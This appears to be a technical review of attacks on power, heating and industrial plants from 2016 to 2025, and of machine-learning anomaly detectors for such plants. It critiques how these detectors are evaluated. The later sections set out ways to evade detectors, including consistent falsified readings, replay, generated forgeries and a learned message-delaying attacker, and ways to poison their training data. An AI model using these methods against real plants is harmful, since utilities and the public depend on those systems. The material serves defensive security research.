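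ICS-CERT compared the two countries' grids only in general terms and did not measure recovery times. The Ukrainian evidence comes from one afternoon, when the attack cut off a small amount of demand and did no serious damage to the power equipment. This evidence supports the claim that a grid would recover more slowly if its staff had lost the ability to work manually. The level of automation is a poor measure of that ability, because a company can automate its substations and still keep its crews in practice.

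### Blinded, but not deceived

The Ukrainian dispatchers knew almost at once that someone else was operating their grid. The engineers at Natanz and FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had displays that wrongly reassured them. The dispatchers had no such display to make them doubt the evidence of a blackout, so they could take a drastic step such as shutting down SCADA.

The dispatchers could not tell where to send crews just from knowing about the attack. Without readings, a dispatcher cannot distinguish a substation with open breakers from one that is working normally, so someone may have to check both, which takes more time and labour.

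Showing closed breakers on the operators' screens while the real ones were open would have gained the attackers little, because customers notice a blackout immediately and telephone to report it. Flooding the call centres would have delayed those reports, but not for long when hundreds of thousands of people had lost power. Deception suited Stuxnet because its damage was slow and happened inside a closed plant. Attackers who wanted a blackout could prolong it more effectively by destroying the equipment needed to restore power.

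## Lost and falsified views in later attacks, 2016–2025

The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 opened breakers by hand and then destroyed the equipment that let dispatchers see the grid. Later attackers automated these steps. Some also targeted protection systems or falsified measurements, as in the attacks in Kyiv, Saudi Arabia, Lviv and Poland.

### Kyiv, December 2016: automated switching

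Late on 17 December 2016, a high-voltage substation in Kyiv belonging to Ukrenergo, Ukraine's transmission grid operator, lost power, blacking out part of the region. This time malware sent the breaker commands, so nobody had to move a cursor. *Win32/Industroyer*, Cherepanov's (2017) analysis for the Slovak anti-virus company ESET, describes modules for four communication standards that substations use.

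Two of these modules could stop the legitimate program that communicated with a remote terminal unit (RTU), a device that collects readings at a remote site and passes on commands, and then take its place. According to Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (the company's name for the malware), one mode sent the "open" command repeatedly, so a breaker that an operator closed from the screen would open again. Operators lost control of the breakers and probably lost part of their view at the same time, since any readings that came through the stopped program would have stopped too.

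A wiper followed one or two hours later, depending on the version. It erased settings that Windows needs to start, along with configuration files for the substation's software.

Another module might have falsified the view. It wrote a status value meaning "out of limits" to certain devices, and Dragos warned that this could make open breakers appear closed to operators. There is no evidence that this happened in Kyiv. Dragos had not seen the module and did not explain how an out-of-limits flag would make an open breaker look closed.

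Ukrenergo's staff switched to manual control and restored power after just over an hour. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) rated this malware's involvement in the outage only "possibly true", because Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding it. Slowik's *Anatomy of an Attack* (2018) made the case much stronger by reconstructing the intrusion from logs and forensic data. The attackers were in the office network by October 2016 and reached the control network on 1 December. They tested one administrator password on more than 100 machines, copied the malware to its targets and set a timer to start it.

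### The blind-restoration argument

Industroyer included a tool that targeted protective relays, which measure the current and voltage on a line and trip a breaker when they detect a fault. The tool used a known flaw in one family of Siemens relays to make them stop responding. Slowik, who worked for Dragos, later argued that this tool revealed the attack's real purpose and that the blackout was only the first step, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*.

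The attackers would open the breakers, wipe the SCADA machines and disable the relays. Staff would then hurry to restore power by hand, with no display to show that the relays were disabled. When they closed the breakers, current would return to equipment without overload protection. A surge could wreck that equipment, and the outage might last months. In this scenario the operators cause the damage by following a correct procedure, like the operator who closes the example tank's outlet because the displayed level is falling.

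The relay tool is the best evidence for this, because disabling relays adds little to a blackout when the breakers are already open. The attackers could also expect Ukrainian crews to restore power quickly by hand, as they had done a year earlier.

But the relay attack failed because of errors in the tool's code, so its intended effect was never observed. E-ISAC noted in 2017 that published analyses did not establish whether the targeted relays were installed or reachable. The tool could also have been meant only to slow repairs, because someone has to visit a disabled relay to reset it, or to spread the blackout to more lines, as Dragos originally thought. At that time Dragos expected such malware to cause outages of hours or perhaps a few days. Slowik accepted that other safeguards in the transmission system might have prevented damage even if the tool had worked.

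The timing also fits the argument poorly. In the samples that Slowik examined, the wiper started two hours after the breaker commands. The power was probably back on by then, so the staff may have restored it before they lost their screens. But attackers who expected another six-hour outage would have thought two hours early enough, so the timing doesn't refute the argument. The order of the steps makes physical damage a plausible aim, but the evidence that the attackers could have achieved it is weak.

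### Saudi Arabia, 2017: an altered safety controller

The relay tool could only switch protection off, but in 2017 attackers tried to reprogram the separate protection system at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, changed the memory of the system's Triconex safety controllers, which are made by the French company Schneider Electric. These controllers have a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the programming position.

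In August 2017, some of the controllers detected a mismatch between the programs in their redundant processors, entered their fail-safe state and shut down the process. This prompted the owner to investigate. An earlier shutdown, in June, had not made anyone suspect an attack.

There is no public evidence that the attackers falsified the operators' screens. The operators could see that the plant had stopped, but their displays didn't show that someone had tampered with the safety program. The known physical effect was lost production. To regain control, the owner had to find the intruders and make sure that the safety controllers were running the right program before restarting the plant.

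The American security company FireEye, which responded to the incident, thought the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. The attackers already had access to the ordinary control system and could have stopped the plant from there, so they had little reason to attack the safety controllers if they only wanted a shutdown.

The example tank shows why the combination is dangerous. Suppose a safety controller with its own level sensor closes the inlet at 3.8 m. If an attacker only freezes the screen, the controller still closes the inlet. If the attacker only raises the threshold to 4.5 m, above the rim, the operators can see the water rise and close the inlet themselves. An attacker who does both removes the automatic protection and hides the rising water, so the operators have no reason to act.

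### Lviv, January 2024: heating controllers that read cold as hot

On the night of 22 January 2024, attackers cut off the heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, in sub-zero weather. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) of Dragos report in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* that the repair took almost two days. Dragos received details of the attack from Ukraine's security service.

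The attackers may have entered the heating company's network nine months earlier, through an internet-facing router that was poorly separated from the heating controllers. On the night of the attack, the attackers replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company relied on, causing a loss of view for the operators.

The attackers also made the controllers report wrong measurements. According to SecurityWeek, the controllers reported that the water was hot when it was cold, so the system stopped heating it and pumped cold water to the buildings. If a controller's target is 60 °C and the reading is 65 °C, it adds no heat, even if the water is really at 15 °C.

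The false readings did harm by misleading the equipment, and they didn't need to fool the operators, who had lost their monitoring. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* lists the firmware change as loss of view but the false measurements as modified parameters. The measurements also count as manipulation of view, because the controllers acted on them.

The attackers did not try to destroy the controllers, so the company could presumably recover by restoring the firmware and correcting the settings, without waiting for new hardware.

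Some specialists dispute this account. Trout Software, which sells industrial security products, summarises objections from SCADASEC, an industrial security forum. According to that summary, the attack affected 324 heating units, half of which had heat again within six hours and all within 13. The two counts could both be right if some units serve more than one building. The durations are harder to reconcile, because Graham and colleagues say that customers, not just the equipment, went without heating for two days.

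The critics also say that this make of controller is mainly used to read heat meters, and doubt that the devices controlled the heating at all. If they are right, false readings would not explain why the water went cold. Graham and colleagues cite the manufacturer's configuration instructions, which describe the devices as process controllers for district heating, hot water and ventilation. The instructions support Graham and colleagues' explanation but don't show how the company in Lviv had set up its controllers.

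The role of the FrostyGoop malware is less certain than the attack. FrostyGoop reads and changes values in any device that uses Modbus, a common industrial communication standard from 1979. Investigators found that the attackers had sent Modbus commands straight to the controllers. Dragos separately found FrostyGoop with a test file that pointed to a controller of the same make. It inferred that the attackers had used the malware, but the critics reply that the controller in the test file was in Romania.

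### Poland, December 2025: farms that kept generating unseen

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms. They damaged equipment in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. These substations are normally unstaffed, so the distribution companies monitor and control them remotely.

According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, the attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto one make of RTU, which then restarted endlessly, and deleted the files on another. They wiped some of the computers that served as local HMIs. They also reset the serial-to-Ethernet converters, then changed their passwords and gave them unreachable addresses. Attackers had ruined the same kind of device in Ukraine in 2015.

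The farms kept generating electricity throughout because the turbines and solar panels could run without the damaged RTUs. However, the distribution companies lost their readings from the substations and could no longer control them remotely. Where the attackers had also wiped the HMI, the site had no working local display either.

According to CERT Polska, the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped, but the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation. In two cases they also deleted essential files from protection relays, which shut down and could not restart. They thus succeeded in disabling protection relays, where the Kyiv attackers had failed, but CERT Polska reports no resulting damage to power equipment.

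Much of the attack depended on default passwords. Where an HMI had a different administrator password, the attackers failed to guess it and the machine was not damaged. They also tried to wipe computers at a large heat and power plant that serves almost half a million people. Security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the wiper on more than 100 machines.

A smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, did stop. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the attackers reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with remote sites. Devices on that network could connect to one another, including a PLC at the plant that still had its default password. CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that took this route.

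At about 7:00, the attackers switched Siemens PLCs into stop mode and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system shut down. The operators could see that the process had stopped but wrongly assumed that a contractor doing maintenance that day had made a mistake. The plant reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other attacks, and needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened.

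The operators began recovering the plant at about 7:30 by resetting the PLCs and reloading their programs from backups. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. But the reset erased the PLCs' logs. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repair while the staff were still blaming a contractor.

### Blinding compared with deceiving

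Attackers took away operators' view in three of the four cases. Evidence of false process readings exists only for Lviv, and their role is disputed.

| Attack | View lost | False readings | Physical effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv, 2016 | Probably some at once; more after the wiper ran | Possible with one module, not observed | Blackout | Manual switching, just over an hour |
| Saudi Arabia, 2017 | None known | None known | Plant shut down safely | Investigation and checks on the safety controllers |
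| Lviv, 2024 | Monitoring of the heating controllers | Cold water reported as hot | Heating cut off | 13 hours or almost two days, depending on the account |
| Poland, 2025 | Substations at 30 or more farms | None known | Farms kept running; one heat and power plant stopped briefly | Plant's PLC programs reloaded from backups |

The Polish attackers needed little knowledge of how a wind farm works. A wiped RTU sends no readings whether the turbines are running or not, so default passwords and corrupted firmware were enough. Stopping the PLCs at the smaller heat and power plant took a week of reconnaissance, but the attackers did not need to know how this would affect steam pressure or water chemistry.

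The Kyiv attack required more knowledge. The attackers had to know which RTU addresses belonged to breakers and how to use the substation's protocols, and Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that they could have tested the malware without the specialised equipment. They did not need to calculate the flow on each line to open a breaker. To damage equipment during the restoration, they would also have needed to understand the protection scheme, and that part of the attack failed.

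Triton required detailed knowledge of one make of safety controller. Using it to cause an accident would also have required knowing which of the plant's limits mattered and how to push the process past them. In Lviv, the attackers had to know which values represented temperature and how the controllers would respond to a false one. They had removed the monitoring, so unlike Stuxnet's makers, they did not need to fake normal readings on the operators' screens.

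These differences help explain why attackers have blinded operators more often than they have deceived them. However, a count of known attacks probably understates deception, because a successful deception looks like normal operation or an ordinary fault. Staff at the smaller Polish plant blamed its shutdown on human error even though nobody had falsified its displays, and they might never have learned of the attack if the attackers had not hit the wind farms on the same day.

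## Machine-learning detectors for industrial processes: how they work and what they catch

An attack that staff mistake for an ordinary fault may still leave readings that conflict, such as a pump shown as running while the flow reads zero. An anomaly detector is a program that learns or is given a description of normal behaviour and raises an alarm when data depart from it. CUSUM and other physics-based detectors need an engineer's model of the plant, which is expensive to build and maintain. For a town's water network, the model must include pipe roughness, pump performance and customer demand. All three are uncertain in practice, according to Taormina, Galelli and colleagues (2018) in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms*.

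Machine learning can replace much of this work with data. A plant's historian stores long records of normal operation, but recordings of attacks are rare, so researchers usually train detectors on normal readings alone. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) points out that normal readings also suit the task because they repeat and move together.

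### How an autoencoder scores a reading

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Suppose an autoencoder monitors the inflow and outflow of the example tank. Both flows vary between 0.3 and 0.5 m³ a minute over the day, but they stay nearly equal because the controller holds the level steady.

During training, the network receives only normal pairs of readings. It compresses each pair into one number and then rebuilds both readings from that number. The training program adjusts the network until the rebuilt readings match the originals as closely as possible. Because the two flows are normally equal, the network gets the closest match by storing their average and using it for both.

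In operation, the detector compares each set of d readings, z, with the rebuilt set, ẑ, and calculates the mean squared error:

R = [(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + (z_d − ẑ_d)²] ÷ d

If the meters show 0.404 and 0.396, the network rebuilds both as 0.400 and the error is 0.000016. If the outlet closes, the readings are 0.4 and 0, the network rebuilds both as 0.2, and the error is 0.04, which is 2,500 times larger.

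The last step is to choose a threshold. *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach* (2020) sets it at a chosen percentile of the errors from a separate validation set. Any later reading with a larger error raises an alarm.

In the tank, the two errors are equal, so the score doesn't show which meter to suspect. The network has learned the same rule an engineer would have written by hand, so freezing the outflow reading at 0.4 defeats it, just as it defeated the water balance.

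Real detectors handle dozens of readings and can learn curved relationships. An autoencoder limited to straight-line relationships amounts to principal component analysis (PCA), a much older and simpler statistical method.

### Forecasts, graphs and mined rules

A forecasting detector predicts the next readings from recent ones and scores the prediction error. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) uses a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier readings. Such a detector can flag a tank level that no longer responds to the inflow. But a full replay of recorded normal readings may cause a large error only when it begins, because the replayed sequence is itself normal.

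Graph-based detectors treat each sensor as a point in a network and learn which sensors help predict which others. The Graph Deviation Network (GDN), a well-known example from 2021, forecasts each reading using these links.

Rule-mining detectors search normal data for rules such as "whenever the inlet valve is open, the inflow is above zero". When a rule is broken, staff can see which devices have conflicting readings. In *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems*, Umer, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) mined seven days of readings for rules with no exceptions. They accepted combinations that occurred in only one of 410,400 seconds, so some rules may be coincidences that a new but harmless situation would break. *SRLR* (2025) instead reconstructs the PLC's control rules as formulas and checks whether the valves and pumps still follow them.

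### Two water testbeds and a competition

Much of this research relies on three datasets. iTrust, a research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, recorded two of them on small working plants, SWaT for water treatment and WADI for water distribution. The third comes from BATADAL, a 2017 competition based on a simulated town water network.

| Dataset | Readings | Normal operation | Attacks |
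|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 51 sensors and actuators, every second | 7 days | 36 or 41, over 4 days |
| WADI | 123 sensors and actuators | 14 days | 15, over 2 days |
| BATADAL | 43 variables, every hour | 365 days | 14, lasting 24 to 110 hours each (64 on average) |

*A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment* (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017) lists 36 attacks on SWaT, while iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)* gives a total of 41. Goh and colleagues altered messages between the SCADA system and the PLCs. In one attack, they switched off the pump that empties a tank and held the tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes to try to make the tank overflow.

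*SRLR* counts 17 attacks that falsified sensor readings and 19 that changed the values of valves or pumps, for a total of 36. Goh and colleagues targeted only one device in each of 26 attacks, so a detector could check the false value against data from the other 50 sensors and actuators.

The BATADAL attackers did more to hide, also falsifying the data the SCADA system received in ten of the 14 attacks. They replayed data in eight and added a changing offset in two. In one attack, a PLC received a false tank level of 0.5 m, so it kept two pumps running for 60 hours. The tank filled to its 6.5 m limit and overflowed, while a second false signal hid the rise from the SCADA system.

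Seven teams competed to detect the last seven attacks. The winners, who used a hydraulic model rather than machine learning, found every attack and wrongly flagged only five of 1,682 safe hours. But Taormina and colleagues note that the organisers had given the teams the same network model that generated the data, an advantage no real utility has. A PCA method also found all seven attacks and wrongly flagged five safe hours, though it missed more of the hours under attack. A forecasting network found six attacks. A team that combined rules with an autoencoder found all seven but wrongly flagged 541 hours, almost a third of the safe time.

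### Recent results and why many scores are too high

Most studies report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged readings that belong to an attack) and recall (the share of attack readings that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors on SWaT. An autoencoder that takes 30 readings at a time scored 0.88, one that takes them one at a time scored 0.87, and PCA scored 0.81. PCA missed 31 percent of the attack data, compared with about 20 percent for the two autoencoders, but it trained in 1.5 seconds instead of about two minutes.

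For PCA and the simpler autoencoder, the readings were split at random between training and test, so a test reading may come one second after an almost identical training reading. In *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Zhong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors only on data recorded after the training data. Across five datasets, methods trained on clean normal data averaged about 39 points, against 54.7 for a simple network trained on labelled anomalies. Few plants have enough recorded attacks to train such a network.

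Accuracy can also be misleading when attacks make up a small share of the data. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports 95 percent accuracy on SWaT's attack data. Only 12 percent of those readings belong to attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 88 percent accurate.

The most disputed scoring practice is point adjustment, which credits a detector with catching a whole attack if it flags any one second of it. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains the original reasoning, which was that one alarm is enough for an operator to look into the event and find the rest.

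However, the method also rewards guessing. A program that flags 1 percent of all seconds at random has a 99.8 percent chance of hitting a ten-minute attack at least once. If attacks fill 12 percent of the test, its adjusted F1 is about 0.96, while its plain F1 is about 0.02. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found the same problem on SWaT:

| Detector | Point-adjusted F1 | Plain F1 |
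|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.963 | 0.218 |
| Anomaly Transformer (deep learning) | 0.941 | 0.765 |
| GDN (deep learning) | 0.866 | 0.810 |
| PCA | 0.895 | 0.833 |

Guessing beats every real detector in the table when scores are point-adjusted, while PCA has the best plain score. Sarfraz and colleagues also replaced GDN with a linear imitation, and the plain F1 barely changed, from 0.810 to 0.808. This is strong evidence that GDN's extra complexity adds little on SWaT, though that may be due as much to SWaT as to deep learning. Even the plain scores are inflated, because Sarfraz and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing the threshold that works best on the test data.

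One remedy is to count whole attacks for recall but individual readings for precision, as the composite score in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) does. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several newer scores on other datasets and found that a single random run rarely produced misleadingly high results, but some scores still failed when a researcher could report the best of several runs. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds that researchers still have no agreed standard.

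The labels also cause scoring errors. After the 12-minute attack on the SWaT tank, the readings took nearly two hours to settle. Alarms during that time correctly indicate that the process is still disturbed, but they count as false because the labelled attack has ended. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found a labelled attack whose times match no entry in the official list, and another so long that catching or missing it biased every detector's score.

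Normal behaviour also changes between training and test. Fourteen SWaT pump signals stay constant in the training data but may change later, so a detector can mistake the harmless start of a backup pump for an attack. The SWaT plant also began with empty tanks, which took five or six hours to fill. The WADI plant was unstable at times, and iTrust's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* records that the centre later removed those readings and corrected the attack dates. Studies that use different versions of the dataset are hard to compare. GDN's plain F1, for example, is 0.347 on a version with 127 sensors and 0.571 on one with 112.

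### Eighty-six false alarms a day

A detector that produces one score a second produces 86,400 a day. If 0.1 percent of normal scores cross the threshold, the result is

86,400 × 0.001 ≈ 86 false alarms a day,

or one every 17 minutes. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the training error. At one score a second, that would mean about 4,300 a day.

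A detector with a good F1 score can still raise too many false alarms in a plant, because attacks are much more common in the test data than in real operation. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of attack seconds and 0.1 percent of normal ones. On a test with 12 percent attack time, 99 percent of its alarms are correct. In a plant that has one ten-minute attack a year, it produces 480 correct alarms and about 31,500 false ones, so only 1.5 percent are correct. By the same reasoning, the recall and F1 of Ozbek and colleagues' simpler autoencoder imply nearly 500 false alarms a day.

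False scores often come in runs, so operators may see fewer separate events than there are false scores. Designers can also require the error to stay above the threshold for some time before the alarm sounds. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) chooses the threshold and the waiting time together, while capping false alarms in the validation data. A longer wait interrupts operators less often but gives an attacker more time before the alarm sounds.

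### Evidence from real plants

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared how well eleven detectors caught disturbances that imitated an attacker's actions, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. It used a simulated chemical process and data from a real facility that circulates sodium. On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the classical methods detected six of the seven disturbances perfectly. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly, and the neural networks did worst. The real data came from only one facility, but the result is a reason to distrust rankings based only on simulations.

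Companies sell machine-learning detectors. *SWaT testbed*, a page by the security company Kaspersky, describes work with data supplied by iTrust. A vendor's test on SWaT doesn't measure how many attacks a product has caught in customers' plants or how many false alarms their operators had to check, and public evidence on both is scarce. Taormina and colleagues call the lack of detailed data from real attacks on water utilities a major limitation of the research.

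A detector may react to a broken level sensor or a faulty pump as it would to an attack. Such an alarm is still useful, but someone has to find the cause. Plants change as equipment wears and demand shifts, so engineers have to retrain detectors or adjust their thresholds. If they do this with recent readings, an attacker who can falsify those readings may influence what the detector accepts as normal.

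## Evading and poisoning machine-learning detectors, 2017–2026

A machine-learning detector relies only on the data it receives, so an attacker can defeat it by changing that data. Evasion changes the readings that reach a trained detector so that it classifies an attack as normal. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the detector learns to classify an attack as normal. Researchers have tried both on industrial detectors, mostly using data from the SWaT, WADI and BATADAL water systems.

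### How a plant differs from a photograph

Most research on evasion concerns image classifiers. An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a photograph can alter any pixel, often by amounts too small to see. The attacker can spend hours on the changes and doesn't have to keep the picture consistent with any other data.

An attacker who changes a plant's process also changes the true readings, and has to hide that change for as long as the attack lasts. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes the constraints that make this hard. The attacker may control only some of the readings, perhaps those that pass through one PLC, and the false readings have to agree with the true ones that still reach the detector. If a pump appears to be off, for example, its speed must read zero.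 The attacker also has to calculate each false reading before the next one is due, and can't safely practise on the real detector, because a failed attempt may set off the alarm.

For an autoencoder, the attacker's task is to choose changes δ that minimise

[(x̂₁ − x₁ − δ₁)² + … + (x̂ₙ − xₙ − δₙ)²] ÷ n

while changing no more than k of the n readings. Here x is the list of true readings and x̂ is what the autoencoder rebuilds from the altered ones. The attack passes if the result is below the alarm threshold.

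An attacker may have to change a reading by a large amount to evade a detector. The autoencoder on the example tank's two flow meters reconstructs each reading as the average of the two. If the outlet closes and the alarm threshold is 0.0001, the attacker must report an outflow of at least 0.38 m³ a minute, close to the normal value, instead of 0. A slight adjustment of the kind that fools an image classifier would not prevent the alarm.

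### One falsified channel or two

Suppose a detector monitors the tank's inflow, outflow and level, and has learned how they normally move together. An attacker closes the outlet, and the real level rises from 3.0 m by 0.2 m a minute. After one minute, the detector receives the following:

| Falsified readings | Inflow | Outflow | Level | Level implied by the flows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
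| None | 0.4 | 0 | 3.2 m | 3.2 m | Alarm, because this never happened in training |
| Level | 0.4 | 0 | 3.0 m | 3.2 m | Alarm, because the readings conflict |
| Level and outflow | 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.0 m | 3.0 m | No alarm |

When an attacker falsifies both the level and the outflow, all three readings look like those from an ordinary minute, and no detector that relies on them alone could identify the attack.

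A second level gauge beyond the attacker's reach would show 3.2 m beside the false 3.0 m, four minutes before the tank overflows. The attacker would then have to falsify three readings out of four. A real plant has many more relationships like this. Closing an outlet may also change the pressure in the pipe and the power a pump draws, and the attacker has to falsify the reading from each extra sensor that responds.

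### Early attacks that forged readings

Feng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Learning-based Framework for Conducting Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems*, assumed an attacker who could intercept some of a plant's data but knew nothing about its detector. The attacker trains two neural networks against each other. The first generates false readings that differ from the true ones by a chosen amount. The second stands in for the unknown detector and is trained to distinguish the false readings from the true ones. The attacker aims to make the false readings so realistic that the second network can no longer identify them.

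The attack was tested on recordings from a laboratory gas pipeline with one pressure sensor, using false readings generated by a neural network. The pressure normally ranged from 0 to about 40 units, and the false readings were meant to be 4 or 8 units too low, which could lead the controller to raise the pressure dangerously. More than 80 percent of them were within one unit of the intended value. The detector forecast each pressure from the previous ten sets of readings and commands. The false pressures set off fewer alarms than the true ones because the network had learned to produce predictable readings, while the real pressure sometimes jumped. Even with a threshold that gave up to 86 false alarms a day, the detector would have caught almost none of the false readings.

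Feng and colleagues then used recordings from the chemical dosing stage of SWaT, falsifying only two sensor readings, one for acidity and one for disinfectant. An attempt succeeded if a dosing pump started at the wrong time before the detector raised an alarm. About 80 percent of 1,000 attempts succeeded against a CUSUM detector that gave one false alarm an hour. At a more sensitive setting, which gave a false alarm every three minutes, about 20 percent still succeeded.

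These success rates depend partly on a rule the researchers added. Because a recording can't respond to an attack, they simulated the pumps and made them start whenever a reading came close to the end of its normal range. The pipeline recording was also short, so the networks went through its training portion 50 times. An attacker who learned from live data, seeing each reading only once, would need about 64 days to see that many readings.

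Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2020) tested detectors that use neural networks to carry information forward from earlier readings. According to Ozbek and colleagues, the study showed that an attacker who controls only some of the variables can mislead these detectors.

Erba and colleagues measured how much that limit on control matters. They attacked an autoencoder with data from BATADAL, which has 43 variables, and from WADI, where they used 82. They compared a plain replay of earlier readings with two calculated attacks. In one, the attacker knows the detector completely and can test each false reading on a copy of it. In the other, the attacker knows only that the plant uses some form of deep learning, and trains a separate autoencoder that turns abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack readings it flagged:

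| Concealment | BATADAL, all readings | BATADAL, one PLC | WADI, all readings | WADI, one PLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Replay | 0 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Calculated, detector known | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Calculated, detector unknown | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.36 |

When the attacker controlled every reading, a plain replay did at least as well as the calculated attacks. When the attacker controls only some readings, a replay can make detection more likely because the old readings conflict with the live ones. In another BATADAL test, replays covering fewer than 40 of the 43 variables raised more alarms than no concealment.

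Erba and colleagues conclude that replay fails when the attacker controls less than 95 percent of the readings, but their results don't fully support this. Replaying the readings of one PLC in BATADAL reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.36, almost as much as the calculated attacks did. On WADI, replaying a few well-chosen readings also lowered recall. The outcome depends on which readings the attacker controls as well as how many. On WADI, controlling four of the 82 readings was enough to reduce recall to 0.12 if the attacker knew the detector.

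An attacker who didn't know the detector needed only sixteen hours of normal WADI readings to train an autoencoder that reduced recall to 0.24. The autoencoder produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds, while an attacker with a copy of the detector needed 0.6 seconds on average, close to WADI's one-second interval. The method also worked against two other types of neural network. *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) also examines the resilience of detectors that learn from process data without a physical model.

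### A learned attacker that only delays messages

All these attackers forged readings, but a more recent one delays messages without changing the values in them. In *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) built a small plant where a Siemens PLC controls the mixing of liquids from two tanks in a third. Their attacker delays messages between the PLC and its valves and level sensor. If the command to close the example tank's inlet arrived three seconds late while the outlet was shut, the level would rise by an extra centimetre. Repeated delays like this spoil the mixture and wear out the valves by making them move more often.

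The attacker consists of two programs that learn by trial and error. One decides when to act and how long the delay should be, and the other picks the messages. After each action they receive a reward,

R = αD + β(1 − C)

where D measures the disturbance to the process and C how detectable the action is. The weights α and β determine how much risk the attacker takes. Pasikhani and colleagues trained the programs in a simulation and then tested them on the physical plant. A cautious version made the plant miss its targets by 3 percent, and a bolder one by 9 percent.

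They tested five neural-network detectors. The table shows their recall against the cautious attacker, before and after adversarial training, a defence that adds evasive attacks to the training data:

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69–0.70 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Partial | 0.28–0.37 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Complete | 0.001 or less | 0.05–0.07 |

When the delays were random, the detectors flagged between 84 and 99 percent of the attack data, and at least 82 percent of their alarms were correct. When the attacker had no knowledge of the detector, the detectors still flagged about 70 percent of the attack data, but only about half of their alarms were correct. If half of the test data came from attacks, a program that flagged 70 percent of it at random would do equally well.

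The physical test makes this study more realistic than one based on recordings. However, the method suits slow processes such as mixing and dosing, where small delays are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Pasikhani and colleagues acknowledge that even a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable in fast machinery and safety systems.

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can slowly defeat a detector that retrains on recent readings. Suppose a detector on the example tank accepts a difference of up to 0.02 m³ a minute between inflow and outflow. Every week it retrains on the readings it has accepted and sets its new limit 10 percent above the largest difference among them. An attacker who controls the outflow reading reports a difference just under the limit each week, so the limit keeps growing and is above 0.4 m³ a minute after 32 weeks. The attacker can then close the outlet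 completely without falsifying the flow readings, because the detector now accepts an outflow of zero as normal.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai studied gradual poisoning of neural networks that keep learning from new data. According to Umer and colleagues, the three researchers altered the training samples in small steps until the detector would miss an attack, and used seven of the attacks recorded at SWaT.

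Other plants train a detector once, from archived readings that should all be normal. Attack readings can end up in such an archive if someone labels them wrongly or exports the wrong hours. In August 2026, Ozbek and colleagues tested the effect by adding attack readings to SWaT's normal training data, in amounts equal to between 1 and 10 percent of the original data.

The detectors that did best on clean data were often the most fragile. At 1 percent, the F1 score of an autoencoder that takes 30 readings at a time fell from 0.88 to 0.44. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures how far a reading is from similar ones in the training data, fell from 0.85 to about 0.34. The simpler autoencoder declined gradually, from 0.87 to 0.57 at 10 percent. PCA, a much older statistical method, never fell more than 0.05 below its clean score of 0.81.

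Much of the difference comes from how these methods work. Ozbek and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour detector that scores a reading by its distance from the fifth-closest training reading, so five stray readings from an attack in the training data can make that attack look normal. PCA fits a few broad patterns to all the data, and a small number of added readings barely changes them.

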